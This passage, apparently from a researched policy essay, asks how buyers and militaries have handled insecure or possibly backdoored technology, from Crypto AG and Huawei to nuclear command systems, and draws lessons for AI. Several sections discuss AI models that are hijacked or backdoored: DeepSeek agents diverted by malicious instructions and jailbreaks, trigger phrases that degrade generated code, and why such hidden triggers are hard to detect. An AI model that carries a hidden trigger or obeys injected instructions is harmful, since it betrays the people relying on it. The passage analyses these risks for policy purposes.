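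The memo also contains some evidence that distrust had slowed adoption. Gates wrote that some companies were moving slowly into online business because computing platforms were not good enough, and that some individuals would not install a new program in case it made their computer unstable. He warned that without trust, people would be unwilling to use Microsoft's new products. He gave no figures and was trying to persuade his staff to change their priorities, but he had better information than most people about what Microsoft's customers were refusing to buy.

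Microsoft then ordered 8,500 engineers to stop writing new code and look for flaws in Windows. The halt lasted two months, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. The effort cost more than $100 million in six months, mostly because of the halt, as Fisher (2002) reported in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*. Microsoft had once hoped to release a new version of Windows for servers by the end of 2001, but the release slipped to the second half of 2002, partly because of the security work, according to eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again*. It finally came out as Windows Server 2003. By then, Microsoft had spent more than $200 million on training over 13,000 employees in secure development.

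The clearest delay in this history therefore came from the seller. Customers kept buying and using Windows, but their complaints eventually threatened Microsoft's future sales, so Microsoft bore some of the loss too. Microsoft slowed down only then, more than 13 years after the Morris worm and long after Windows had become the standard. Anderson's account predicts this order of events, because a firm that has already won its market can take the time to work on security.

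The correction was also uneven. In January 2003 another worm, Slammer, struck Microsoft's database software. Cherry observed in *Slammer Worm* (2003) that customers now had to worry that each Microsoft product team might need its own crisis before it changed. Microsoft began releasing repairs on a monthly schedule in 2003 and published its secure development process in 2008, according to its *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

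### Moving the bill for card fraud

American payment cards come closer to an experiment, because the rule about who pays changed on a known date. For decades the cards stored their data on a magnetic strip, which criminals could copy to make counterfeits. Cards with a microchip are much harder to copy, but the United States adopted them later than many other developed countries, as King (2019) notes in *Future of U.S. Fraud in Post-EMV Environment*. The bank that issued a card normally bore the loss from a counterfeit, so a shop that bought a terminal to read chips would have been paying to save the bank money.

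A rule change in October 2015 made shops without chip terminals pay for fraud committed there with counterfeit copies of chip cards (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*).

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Losses from counterfeit cards | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
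| Fraudulent card payments of all kinds | 63.5 million | 71.4 million |

These figures come from the Federal Reserve (2018). Visa counted 1.81 million merchants with chip terminals at the end of 2016, more than twice as many as a year earlier. They accounted for only 39% of merchant locations, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Says Chip Cards Reduced Counterfeit Fraud By 66 Percent*, so most shops were still accepting the new risk more than a year after the change. This may have been sensible for a café that rarely sees a counterfeit card.

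Merchants who now bore the loss kept taking cards, and many bought a terminal to escape the liability. A rule of this kind encourages people to adopt the safeguard but gives them little reason to give up the risky activity. A law that made companies liable for their AI agents' actions unless they had installed approved controls would probably have the same effect. Whether it made anyone safer would depend on the controls, as the British banks' unhelpful hardware shows.

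Chips worked against counterfeiting, but they don't stop a criminal from typing a stolen card number into a website. This helps explain why the total number of fraudulent payments rose by 12% while counterfeiting fell. It is also uncertain how much of the change the liability rule caused. Banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, which made chip terminals more useful, and Security Magazine's *Debit Fraud Loss Rates Decline After Chip Cards Introduced* reports that an estimated 80% of American debit cards had chips after the first full year.

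Cardholders seem to have been largely indifferent to fraud. Criminals made 30.4 million fraudulent payments with credit cards in 2015, more than twice the 14.0 million of three years earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018). American law and card companies' rules protect cardholders from nearly all such losses, so they had little reason to go back to cash.

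### Where the comparison with AI weakens

People could adopt insecure software first and repair it later. Berkeley's programmers fixed the flaws behind the Morris worm in about a day, and Microsoft released a patch for the flaw Code Red exploited more than three weeks before the main outbreak. A developer that finds a backdoor in its model may have no comparable fix, because it must retrain the model and then show that the behaviour has gone. A model that runs on its developer's own computers is easier to correct in one respect, because the developer can replace it for every customer at once, whereas in 2001 Microsoft had to wait for millions of people to install its patch. Developers cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

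The losses were also mostly bounded. Code Red's $2.6 billion was spread over hundreds of thousands of machines, and the American card industry could absorb $3 billion of counterfeiting in a year. An industry can survive losses on this scale and learn from them. Some failures of AI agents will be similarly bounded, such as a wrecked database or a fraudulent payment. But an army whose weapons turn on it may not get a chance to fix them, so the record of commercial software is a poor guide to how armies will behave.

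The insecure technologies of the past did not act on their own, either. A cash machine operated only when a customer used it, and a worm followed a fixed script. The Code Red worm spread until the 19th of each month, attacked a White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then became dormant. Two researchers disassembled it in a night and could tell everyone what it would do next. An AI agent can choose its own targets and try something else when a defence stops it, and nobody can yet read a model's parameters and work out what it will do.

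## What buyers do when they suspect a hidden backdoor

The flaws behind the internet worms were accidents, and anyone could verify them once they were found. A deliberate backdoor is harder to deal with because whoever planted it will try to hide it, and if a customer notices something odd, the supplier can call it a mistake. Buyers who suspected backdoors in cipher machines, telephone networks, voting machines and, most recently, Chinese AI models have usually had to decide what to do without knowing whether they were right.

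### Crypto AG and the customers who complained

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries for their spies, soldiers and diplomats. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the Washington Post's 2020 investigation, which drew on the CIA's classified history of the scheme. Friendly governments got secure machines, while most others got machines whose output looked random but followed a pattern that code-breakers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) could exploit. With some of these machines, the NSA could break messages in seconds that might otherwise have taken months. The owners wanted weaknesses that would pass the usual statistical tests and look like human error if anyone found them.

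Several customers did find weaknesses, or suspected them. Crypto Museum, a Dutch museum of cipher machines, has pieced together what happened when they complained.

| Customer | Complaint | Company's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Egypt, 1976 | They had found a weakness in one model | Fitted a new algorithm, which the NSA could still break with more computing power | They accepted the repair |
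| Argentine navy, 1979 | It had found a weakness in the company's main product line | Offered a replacement that the NSA had designed | It accepted the replacement |
| Chile, early 1980s | The algorithms were weak, and it might buy from a rival, Datotek | Said Datotek would not get an export licence, and promised Chile an algorithm of its own | It stayed |
| Argentina, 1982 | Britain had read its messages during the Falklands War | Blamed old voice scramblers and called the main machines unbreakable | It kept buying |
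| Egypt, 1980s | The machines were insecure, though it could not say how | Decided that the Egyptians were guessing | It moved to an Austrian supplier, Mils, which the BND also controlled |

These responses worked because a customer could check only for the weakness it already knew about, and the repaired machine passed that check. AI developers could reassure customers in the same way. If a customer finds a trigger and the developer retrains the model, the customer can confirm that the trigger no longer works, but not that the model has no others.

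Customers also had few safe alternatives. According to Crypto Museum, Western intelligence controlled most makers of cipher machines. The main exception was another Swiss firm, Gretag. The NSA could read about 7% of the traffic from new Gretag machines, compared with 96% from Crypto AG's electronic ones. Turkey correctly suspected one machine it was offered and refused it. It then bought what looked like a secure NATO model, but the NSA, Dutch intelligence and the manufacturer, Philips, had altered it to make its traffic readable. Iraq began making its own equipment. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG.

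A buyer has little reason to change suppliers if the alternatives are equally suspect. Suppose a government values the secrecy of its messages at 100 and would spend 10 to replace its machines. Switching is worthwhile only if the new supplier is at least ten percentage points less likely to be compromised. If all suppliers are equally likely to be compromised, the government should keep its current machines, whether it estimates that chance at 10% or 90%. At 90%, though, it should also stop using any supplier's machines for secret messages.

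### Iran's suspicions and the arrest of Hans Bühler

In April 1986 President Reagan blamed Libya for the bombing of a Berlin disco and described messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. His description made it clear that the Americans had read them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG encryption machines. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, that same year, but Iran kept buying from the company.

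In March 1992 Iran arrested Bühler in Tehran and held him for nine months. The Daily Herald presents the arrest as a delayed response to the suspicions of 1986, but Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* reports that Iran accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol, and never mentioned rigged machines. It also reports that the CIA later concluded that Iran had wanted someone to trade for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. The BND secretly paid $1 million for Bühler's release. He had known nothing about the company's owners, but he came home suspicious and began accusing the company in public.

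Bühler could not prove the accusation. The Swiss federal police had examined some of the company's machines years earlier, after an engineer named Peter Frutiger filed a complaint. They found that the algorithms were not what they should have been, but they did not have enough evidence to go to court. When Bühler went to the police in 1993, a Swiss military intelligence official told the CIA that he could make sure any investigation found no manipulation. The police closed a further inquiry in December 1994. A court then ruled that Bühler would have to prove the accusations and the company would have to prove that nobody had tampered with its machines. Bühler settled in 1995 before either had to do so, and agreed to declare the accusations groundless.

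The company still lost customers because of the publicity. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, among them Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran, which had as much reason for suspicion as any of them, started buying again almost at once. Der Spiegel (1996) still listed Iran, Iraq and Libya among the company's customers. None of these sources explains Iran's decision. Iran may have had few other suppliers to choose from, since American allies controlled most of the industry.

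The company's decline had other causes besides the scandal. It made no profit in 1987, five years before the arrest, during a recession and at a time when many governments were developing their own equipment. By the mid-1990s it survived on American money. Yet some governments kept using its machines for decades, often because they never got around to replacing them. Swissinfo's *The countries that trusted bugged Swiss encryption devices* reports that Switzerland approved about 2,600 exports of secure communication technology between 1997 and 2019. Libya was among the largest buyers between 2001 and 2008, at just under 10 million francs. Three companies made most of these sales, so Crypto AG's share is unclear from the figures, but they show that governments kept buying Swiss encryption despite years of public accusations.

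### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip with a publicly disclosed backdoor. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies. Each call would begin with a block of data that investigators with legal authority and both halves of the key could use to unscramble the conversation.

Buyers had good evidence that the Clipper chip's encryption was strong. The NSA kept the algorithm secret, but a panel of outside experts reviewed it and found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. Critics doubted that the government should hold the keys. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that when the government asked for public comments, only two of the 320 it received were favourable. In a poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

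No law allowed the government to make the Clipper chip compulsory, so it tried to create a market by buying large numbers of Clipper devices itself. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) describes this as an attempt to rig the market, which failed when the public refused to buy. The government also persuaded AT&T to recall a device with ordinary encryption and sell a Clipper version instead. AT&T was the only company to produce a full Clipper product. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that the product cost more than $1,000 when software was making encryption almost free.

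Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994. The chip would decrypt a call only if the block of data meant for investigators passed a check, but the check was just 16 bits long. With about 65,000 attempts, a user could find a fake block that passed, then use the strong encryption while locking the government out. The flaw threatened the government's access but left callers' privacy intact, so it gave ordinary buyers no new reason to refuse the chip, although Kehl and colleagues call its discovery the final blow. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because of the cost and because a database of everyone's keys would have been such an attractive target. The chip was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

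Buyers could easily refuse the Clipper chip because hardly any had one to remove. They could keep making ordinary, unencrypted phone calls, and they could encrypt email and files with Pretty Good Privacy, a program Philip Zimmermann had released in 1991.

The government had more success with export rules, which were less visible. They generally limited the encryption in software sold abroad to keys of 40 bits or fewer, while Clipper's 80-bit keys allowed about a trillion times as many possibilities. Froomkin found that the American mass market ended up with the weak encryption too, because most companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product. Many people who rejected Clipper, a strong cipher to which the government would hold keys, were therefore using encryption weak enough for the government to break.

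The government revived the idea several times, with private companies holding the keys, and gave up by the end of the decade. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that it gave up mainly because technology companies warned that the policy would limit the industry's growth abroad. If so, foreign customers' distrust mattered most, since they had no reason to buy a product to which the American government held the keys.

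### Huawei

Buyers of Clipper knew about the backdoor, whereas Britain spent ten years looking for reasons to trust or distrust Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. It feared that China's government could order the company to spy on foreign networks or switch them off. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where its security-cleared staff examined its products under British supervision. A board that included British intelligence officials oversaw the centre and reported on it each year.

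The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks Huawei posed to national security. It repeated this in 2019 and 2020. The problem was poor engineering: inspectors could not reliably show that the Huawei source code they had examined was the code running in British networks, and they found many old copies of a common security program, some with known flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in the 2019 report that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter networks through the connections provided for police wiretaps. They published no evidence, and Huawei denied the claim.

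Those findings did not lead Britain to ban Huawei. In January 2020 the government barred it from the most sensitive parts of the network but let it supply up to 35% of the rest. In May the United States stopped chipmakers that used American technology from supplying Huawei. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and that they could not vouch for the redesigned products. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected the restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

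American pressure was therefore the immediate cause, although the sanctions also made an already weak inspection less useful. The seven-year deadline suggests that ministers did not expect imminent sabotage. They could order Huawei's removal because operators had two other large suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia, but a faster removal would have risked cutting off customers.

Removal was expensive in the United States even though its largest operators had mostly avoided Huawei. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small operators replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The operators asked for about $5.6 billion, and many kept the equipment running while they waited for the rest, which Congress did not provide until December 2024. German operators, which relied heavily on Huawei, agreed with their government in July 2024 to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the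 end of 2026 and to replace Chinese management software elsewhere in the networks by the end of 2029, but they could keep the antennas. Hungary and many African countries continued to buy from Huawei, which was often cheaper and had built much of the equipment they already used.

### Voting machines

In 2006, about 90% of voters in the Netherlands were using voting machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. A group of activists bought some that year and showed on national television that someone with brief access to a machine could replace its software and change the results. They also showed that a radio receiver could sometimes pick up which party a voter had chosen. They had no evidence that anyone had done either in an election.

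A few weeks before the November 2006 election, the government withdrew another manufacturer's machines, including those used in Amsterdam, because their radio signals were too strong. It kept the Nedap machines for that election but took extra precautions. In 2007 an official commission recommended paper ballots that voters could check, and the Nedap machines lost their approval. In May 2008 the government decided that the country would vote with paper and red pencil.

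About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 parliamentary election. In March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. The court let the result stand, since nobody had shown that the machines had made errors or been tampered with. The voters who brought the case only had to show that a voter could not have found a backdoor, whereas Bühler would have had to prove that Crypto AG's machines were rigged.

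After the disputed presidential count in Florida in 2000, Congress paid states to replace their punch-card voting machines, and many bought touchscreens that kept no paper record. In 2006, about 18,000 people who voted in Sarasota County, Florida, had no vote recorded in a race for Congress that was decided by 369 votes. GAO later tested the machines and found no sign that they had caused this, and a confusing screen layout may have been to blame. But there were no paper ballots to recount, and in 2007 Florida passed a law to replace most of its touchscreens with paper ballots and scanners.

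Other states were slower, partly because counties had just paid for their machines. Russian interference in the 2016 election added to the pressure, and in 2018 Congress provided $380 million for election security. Christopher Krebs, who ran the federal agency CISA during the 2020 election, said about 95% of votes that year had a paper record, up from about 82% in 2016.

The Dutch returned to counting votes by hand. Most American counties still count them by machine, but officials can check a sample of the paper ballots afterwards or recount them all. On the scale used earlier for AI agents, the Dutch gave the decision back to people, while the Americans made later review possible.

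### Chinese open-weight models

Companies and governments now face a similar choice over Chinese AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents built on a later version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses are serious for an agent that reads strangers' emails, but unlike a hidden backdoor, they can be measured by anyone.

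In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published results that look more like a backdoor. It asked R1 to write programs and added irrelevant details to some of the requests. Without those details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27%. CrowdStrike ran the model on its own machines, so DeepSeek could not have altered the answers as they came in. But CrowdStrike suggested that the extra flaws were an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. It did not think that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write bad code for Tibetans.

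A difference of this size is hard for a buyer to notice. A tester would need about 400 programs written with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. The tester would also have to guess the phrase. CrowdStrike knew to look for politically sensitive terms, but a saboteur could choose a phrase with no obvious meaning.

Neither study established that a Chinese developer or the Chinese state had planted a backdoor, and neither could rule one out, because both tested only for particular weaknesses. But researchers have established that such backdoors are possible and take few resources to make, as the experiment with 250 malicious documents showed.

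Within weeks of R1's release, Taiwan, Australia and several American states banned DeepSeek from government systems. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. The governments' main concern was that DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China, which a company can avoid by running the model on its own computers.

Many US companies use Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. In 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs call the trend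 a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as a substitute.

The companies may disagree with the chairs about the risk, but their incentives differ too. Airbnb would lose business if a Chinese model gave its customers bad advice, but if hidden flaws in code from many companies helped China in a war, most of the loss would fall on others. A company that weighs only its own losses could reasonably use a model that its government would reject.

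### Proof, substitutes and authority

| Case | Evidence of a deliberate backdoor when buyers decided | Substitute | Who could impose a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Strong suspicion, no public proof | Few, and many also compromised | Each government, for itself | Some left, many stayed |
| Clipper | Announced openly | Software, or no encryption | Nobody needed to | Buyers refused it |
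| Huawei in Britain | None public | Ericsson and Nokia | The government | Removal over seven years |
| Voting machines | None, though activists showed that tampering was possible | Paper | Governments, courts and legislatures | Withdrawal or a paper record |
| Chinese AI models | None public | American models, often dearer | Governments, so far mainly for their own use | Official bans, growing business use |

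Buyers have reversed their decisions without waiting for proof. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany all acted without evidence that anyone had used a backdoor, and the governments that left Crypto AG in the 1990s did so about 25 years before the proof came out. Waiting would have served Crypto AG's customers poorly, because only the people reading their messages could have supplied proof.

Having a usable substitute mattered more. Buyers who gave up a suspect product completely always had another way to do the same job. One substitute, paper ballots, also had a design that no foreign supplier could tamper with. Crypto AG's customers had the authority to switch, but many could not find a supplier they had better reason to trust. Five cases cannot settle the matter, especially because the most successful backdoors may never have been discovered.

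Government authority mattered most where the product was already in use and someone else would have to pay to replace it. Without a government order, British operators would probably have kept their Huawei equipment, as German operators did for years. Companies that use Chinese models are in a similar position, except that replacing a model can be much quicker than replacing thousands of radio masts. The cost will depend on how much software they have built around the model. If American models stay more expensive and no law forbids Chinese ones, these cases suggest that most of these companies will keep using Chinese models, even if they become more suspicious of them.

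Changing suppliers does not mean delegating less. Britain still has 5G, and the governments that left Crypto AG kept encrypting their messages with machines. Only the Dutch and the Germans returned to manual work, giving up voting machines for paper ballots counted by hand. This was practical because the counting takes one evening every few years. A company that has handed its programming to AI agents would find it much harder to return to human programmers.

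## Whether military rivalry overrides distrust of automation

Competition should be most likely to override distrust of automation in war, where falling behind can mean defeat. But armed forces also have unusually good reasons for caution, because a weapon that fires at the wrong moment can kill people on its own side or start an unwanted war. They were weighing these two dangers long before they had AI, first with nuclear weapons and then with automated air defences.

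### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), described the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to go off otherwise. Measures that help with one aim often hurt the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer from firing a missile will also stop a loyal officer who has not received the code.

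How sure a leader should be before firing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *E* be the harm from firing in error and *L* the harm from being too late. On average, firing is the better choice only if the chance that an attack is real exceeds *E*/(*E* + *L*). If *E* is 100 and *L* is 50, the leader should be at least 67% sure. If *L* is only 5, because submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate, the leader should be at least 95% sure.

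In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop the allies from flying off with them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, resisted such locks on its own weapons. A Soviet first strike might have killed the people who held the codes or cut their communications, leaving all the locked warheads useless. Jammed locks would have mattered much less, since a 1% failure rate would disable only ten warheads in a force of 1,000.

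Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had installed locks on its Minuteman missiles as ordered, but then set every code to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Nobody disputes that the Navy's missile submarines went without coded locks for much longer, because a submarine could easily lose contact with Washington in a war.

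Within the armed forces, then, the fear of acting too late was often stronger than the fear of error, and civilians had to impose the lock as a safeguard. But the officers who resisted the lock distrusted it, and it was itself an automatic device. They were not trying to hand the decision to a machine, and their distrust left more power with people.

### Three false alarms

Computers that warned of nuclear attack gave both superpowers good reason to distrust them.

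| Date | What the computers showed | Cause | Why people doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Data from a training exercise had entered the live American system | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Two Soviet missiles, then 200 | A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents | The numbers kept changing, and the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds | A real attack would probably have been larger, and radars showed nothing |

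In 1979 American fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors, though he later said he had thought the odds that he was right were about even.

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises the alarm. Suppose it detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm means only about a 1% chance that missiles are coming. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack is 1% a day, the same alarm means a 91% chance. A leader who needed to be 67% sure would then launch, while one who needed to be 95% sure would wait for more evidence.

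People prevented disaster in these cases because they had other sensors to consult and a few minutes to do it. A machine could also have been programmed not to act on one source alone. It would have been harder to program one to recognise, as Petrov did, that an attack with five missiles made no military sense. The record may also make human judgement look more reliable than it is, because if an officer had trusted a false alarm, the resulting war might have left no one to record it.

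Neither country gave up its computers. The Americans built a separate site for testing software and added checks on the messages between their command centres. They continued to rely on computers for warning but left the decision to launch to people.

### Perimeter and the human role it kept

The Soviet Union went furthest towards automatic retaliation. It put its Perimeter system on duty in 1985 because it feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they gave an order. Outsiders know about the system mainly from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

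By these accounts, Perimeter worked in four steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave permission in advance for a launch.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the high command.
4. If there had been explosions and the command was silent, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

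The designers also considered a version with no crew, but the Soviet military rejected it. Even so, the crew would have had little information of their own and strong reasons to follow procedure, so it is hard to know how much of a check they were.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. This reduced *L*, the harm from being too late. Soviet leaders automated part of their retaliation partly because they could not trust their early warning, and the automation gave them more time to question a warning. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still operating, but outsiders do not know whether people still have the same role in it.

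Nuclear states have so far been cautious with AI as well. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into their nuclear command systems or formal launch decisions. Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, worries more that AI could influence those decisions indirectly. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many other systems feed information into them. An AI system that sorts satellite images or summarises intelligence could shape what a president believes without the president knowing. People under stress and short of time also tend to trust machines too much.

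The restraint is therefore narrow. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out one senator's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

### Patriot in Iraq

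Air defence crews have far less time to decide than a president. Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has one mode in which it fires when an operator presses a button and another in which it fires by itself at certain threats unless the crew stops it.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a US Army Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery failed because a small timing error in its software had grown over 100 hours of continuous running.

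The opposite error occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado bomber returning to base, and its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

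The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. Its inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a fuller picture of the airspace.

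According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. Requiring human approval therefore gave no protection, because the crew knew little beyond what the computer had told them.

A day or so later, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

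On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, operators had kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss as a precaution, so that the system could not fire without a further human step. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

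In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. The task force criticised the unreliable identification equipment, the batteries' poor links to the wider air-defence network, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

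Three dangerous mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 14,000, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. Ordinary trials could easily have missed the problem, because testers would have needed about 41,000 simulated flights without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 14,000.

The Army kept Patriot in service throughout. If we count only lives, and compare the two men in the Tornado with the 28 soldiers at Dhahran, a crew should fire when the chance that a threat is real exceeds 2/(2 + 28), or about 7%. This calculation shows why a crew that doubted the computer might fire anyway, although no commander decides this way and it leaves out the damage that friendly fire does to an alliance. The coalition responded to the friendly-fire deaths by changing procedures for identifying aircraft and deciding when to fire, and the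 Army later revised Patriot's software and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, argued in 2017 that crews still had too little training to supervise so much automation well.

Rivalry overrode distrust here in that commanders kept using a weapon that had killed people on their own side. Distrust changed the safeguards, and the loss of the F/A-18 suggests that a safeguard improvised during a war can introduce a new kind of failure.

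### Two sets of orders

Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. Before fielding, they must verify that realistic tests have covered an enemy's possible countermeasures, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The directive lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure, so the Pentagon was considering compromised systems as well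 as unreliable ones.

The review has large gaps, and they are widest where delay would be most harmful. It does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed systems. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or overwhelming attack and target equipment rather than people, which is the main use of the Patriot system. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

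The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the directive was revised in 2023, says that phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, thought the basic approach was sound. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that the Pentagon has never made clear what level of human judgement is "appropriate" and that the review process is not very transparent. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how often the review has stopped or delayed a weapon.

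On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy in a memo to senior military leaders (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "imperfect alignment", but in context it seems to cover any AI system that does not quite do what its users want, including a misaligned model.

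| | Directive 3000.09 | January 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons | All military AI, from office software to battle management |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts | Remove "blockers" in testing and certification, among other areas |
| New versions | A new senior review if the algorithms or uses differ substantially | The latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release |
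| Exceptions | The deputy secretary can waive the review | A monthly board can waive requirements that are not in law |
| Aim | Reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level | Increase the speed of deployment and the use of AI |

The public text of the strategy doesn't mention the directive, so the review is still required. But the directive is Pentagon policy, not law, and Hegseth also ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo. As worded, the new board's power to waive non-statutory requirements could extend to the directive. The Senate committee's bill would remove that doubt by writing the review into law, and would also require the Pentagon to keep records of failures and near misses. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the budget of its operational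 testing office by two-thirds.

Hegseth's sentence is a plain argument for preemption. He accepts that the models may be flawed but argues that delay is worse. In the earlier example of the deployer with a rival, a 22% chance of losing the prize justified deploying at once if second place meant a loss of 10. If defeat meant a loss of 100, the same as the loss from a compromised model, a chance of about 4% would be enough.

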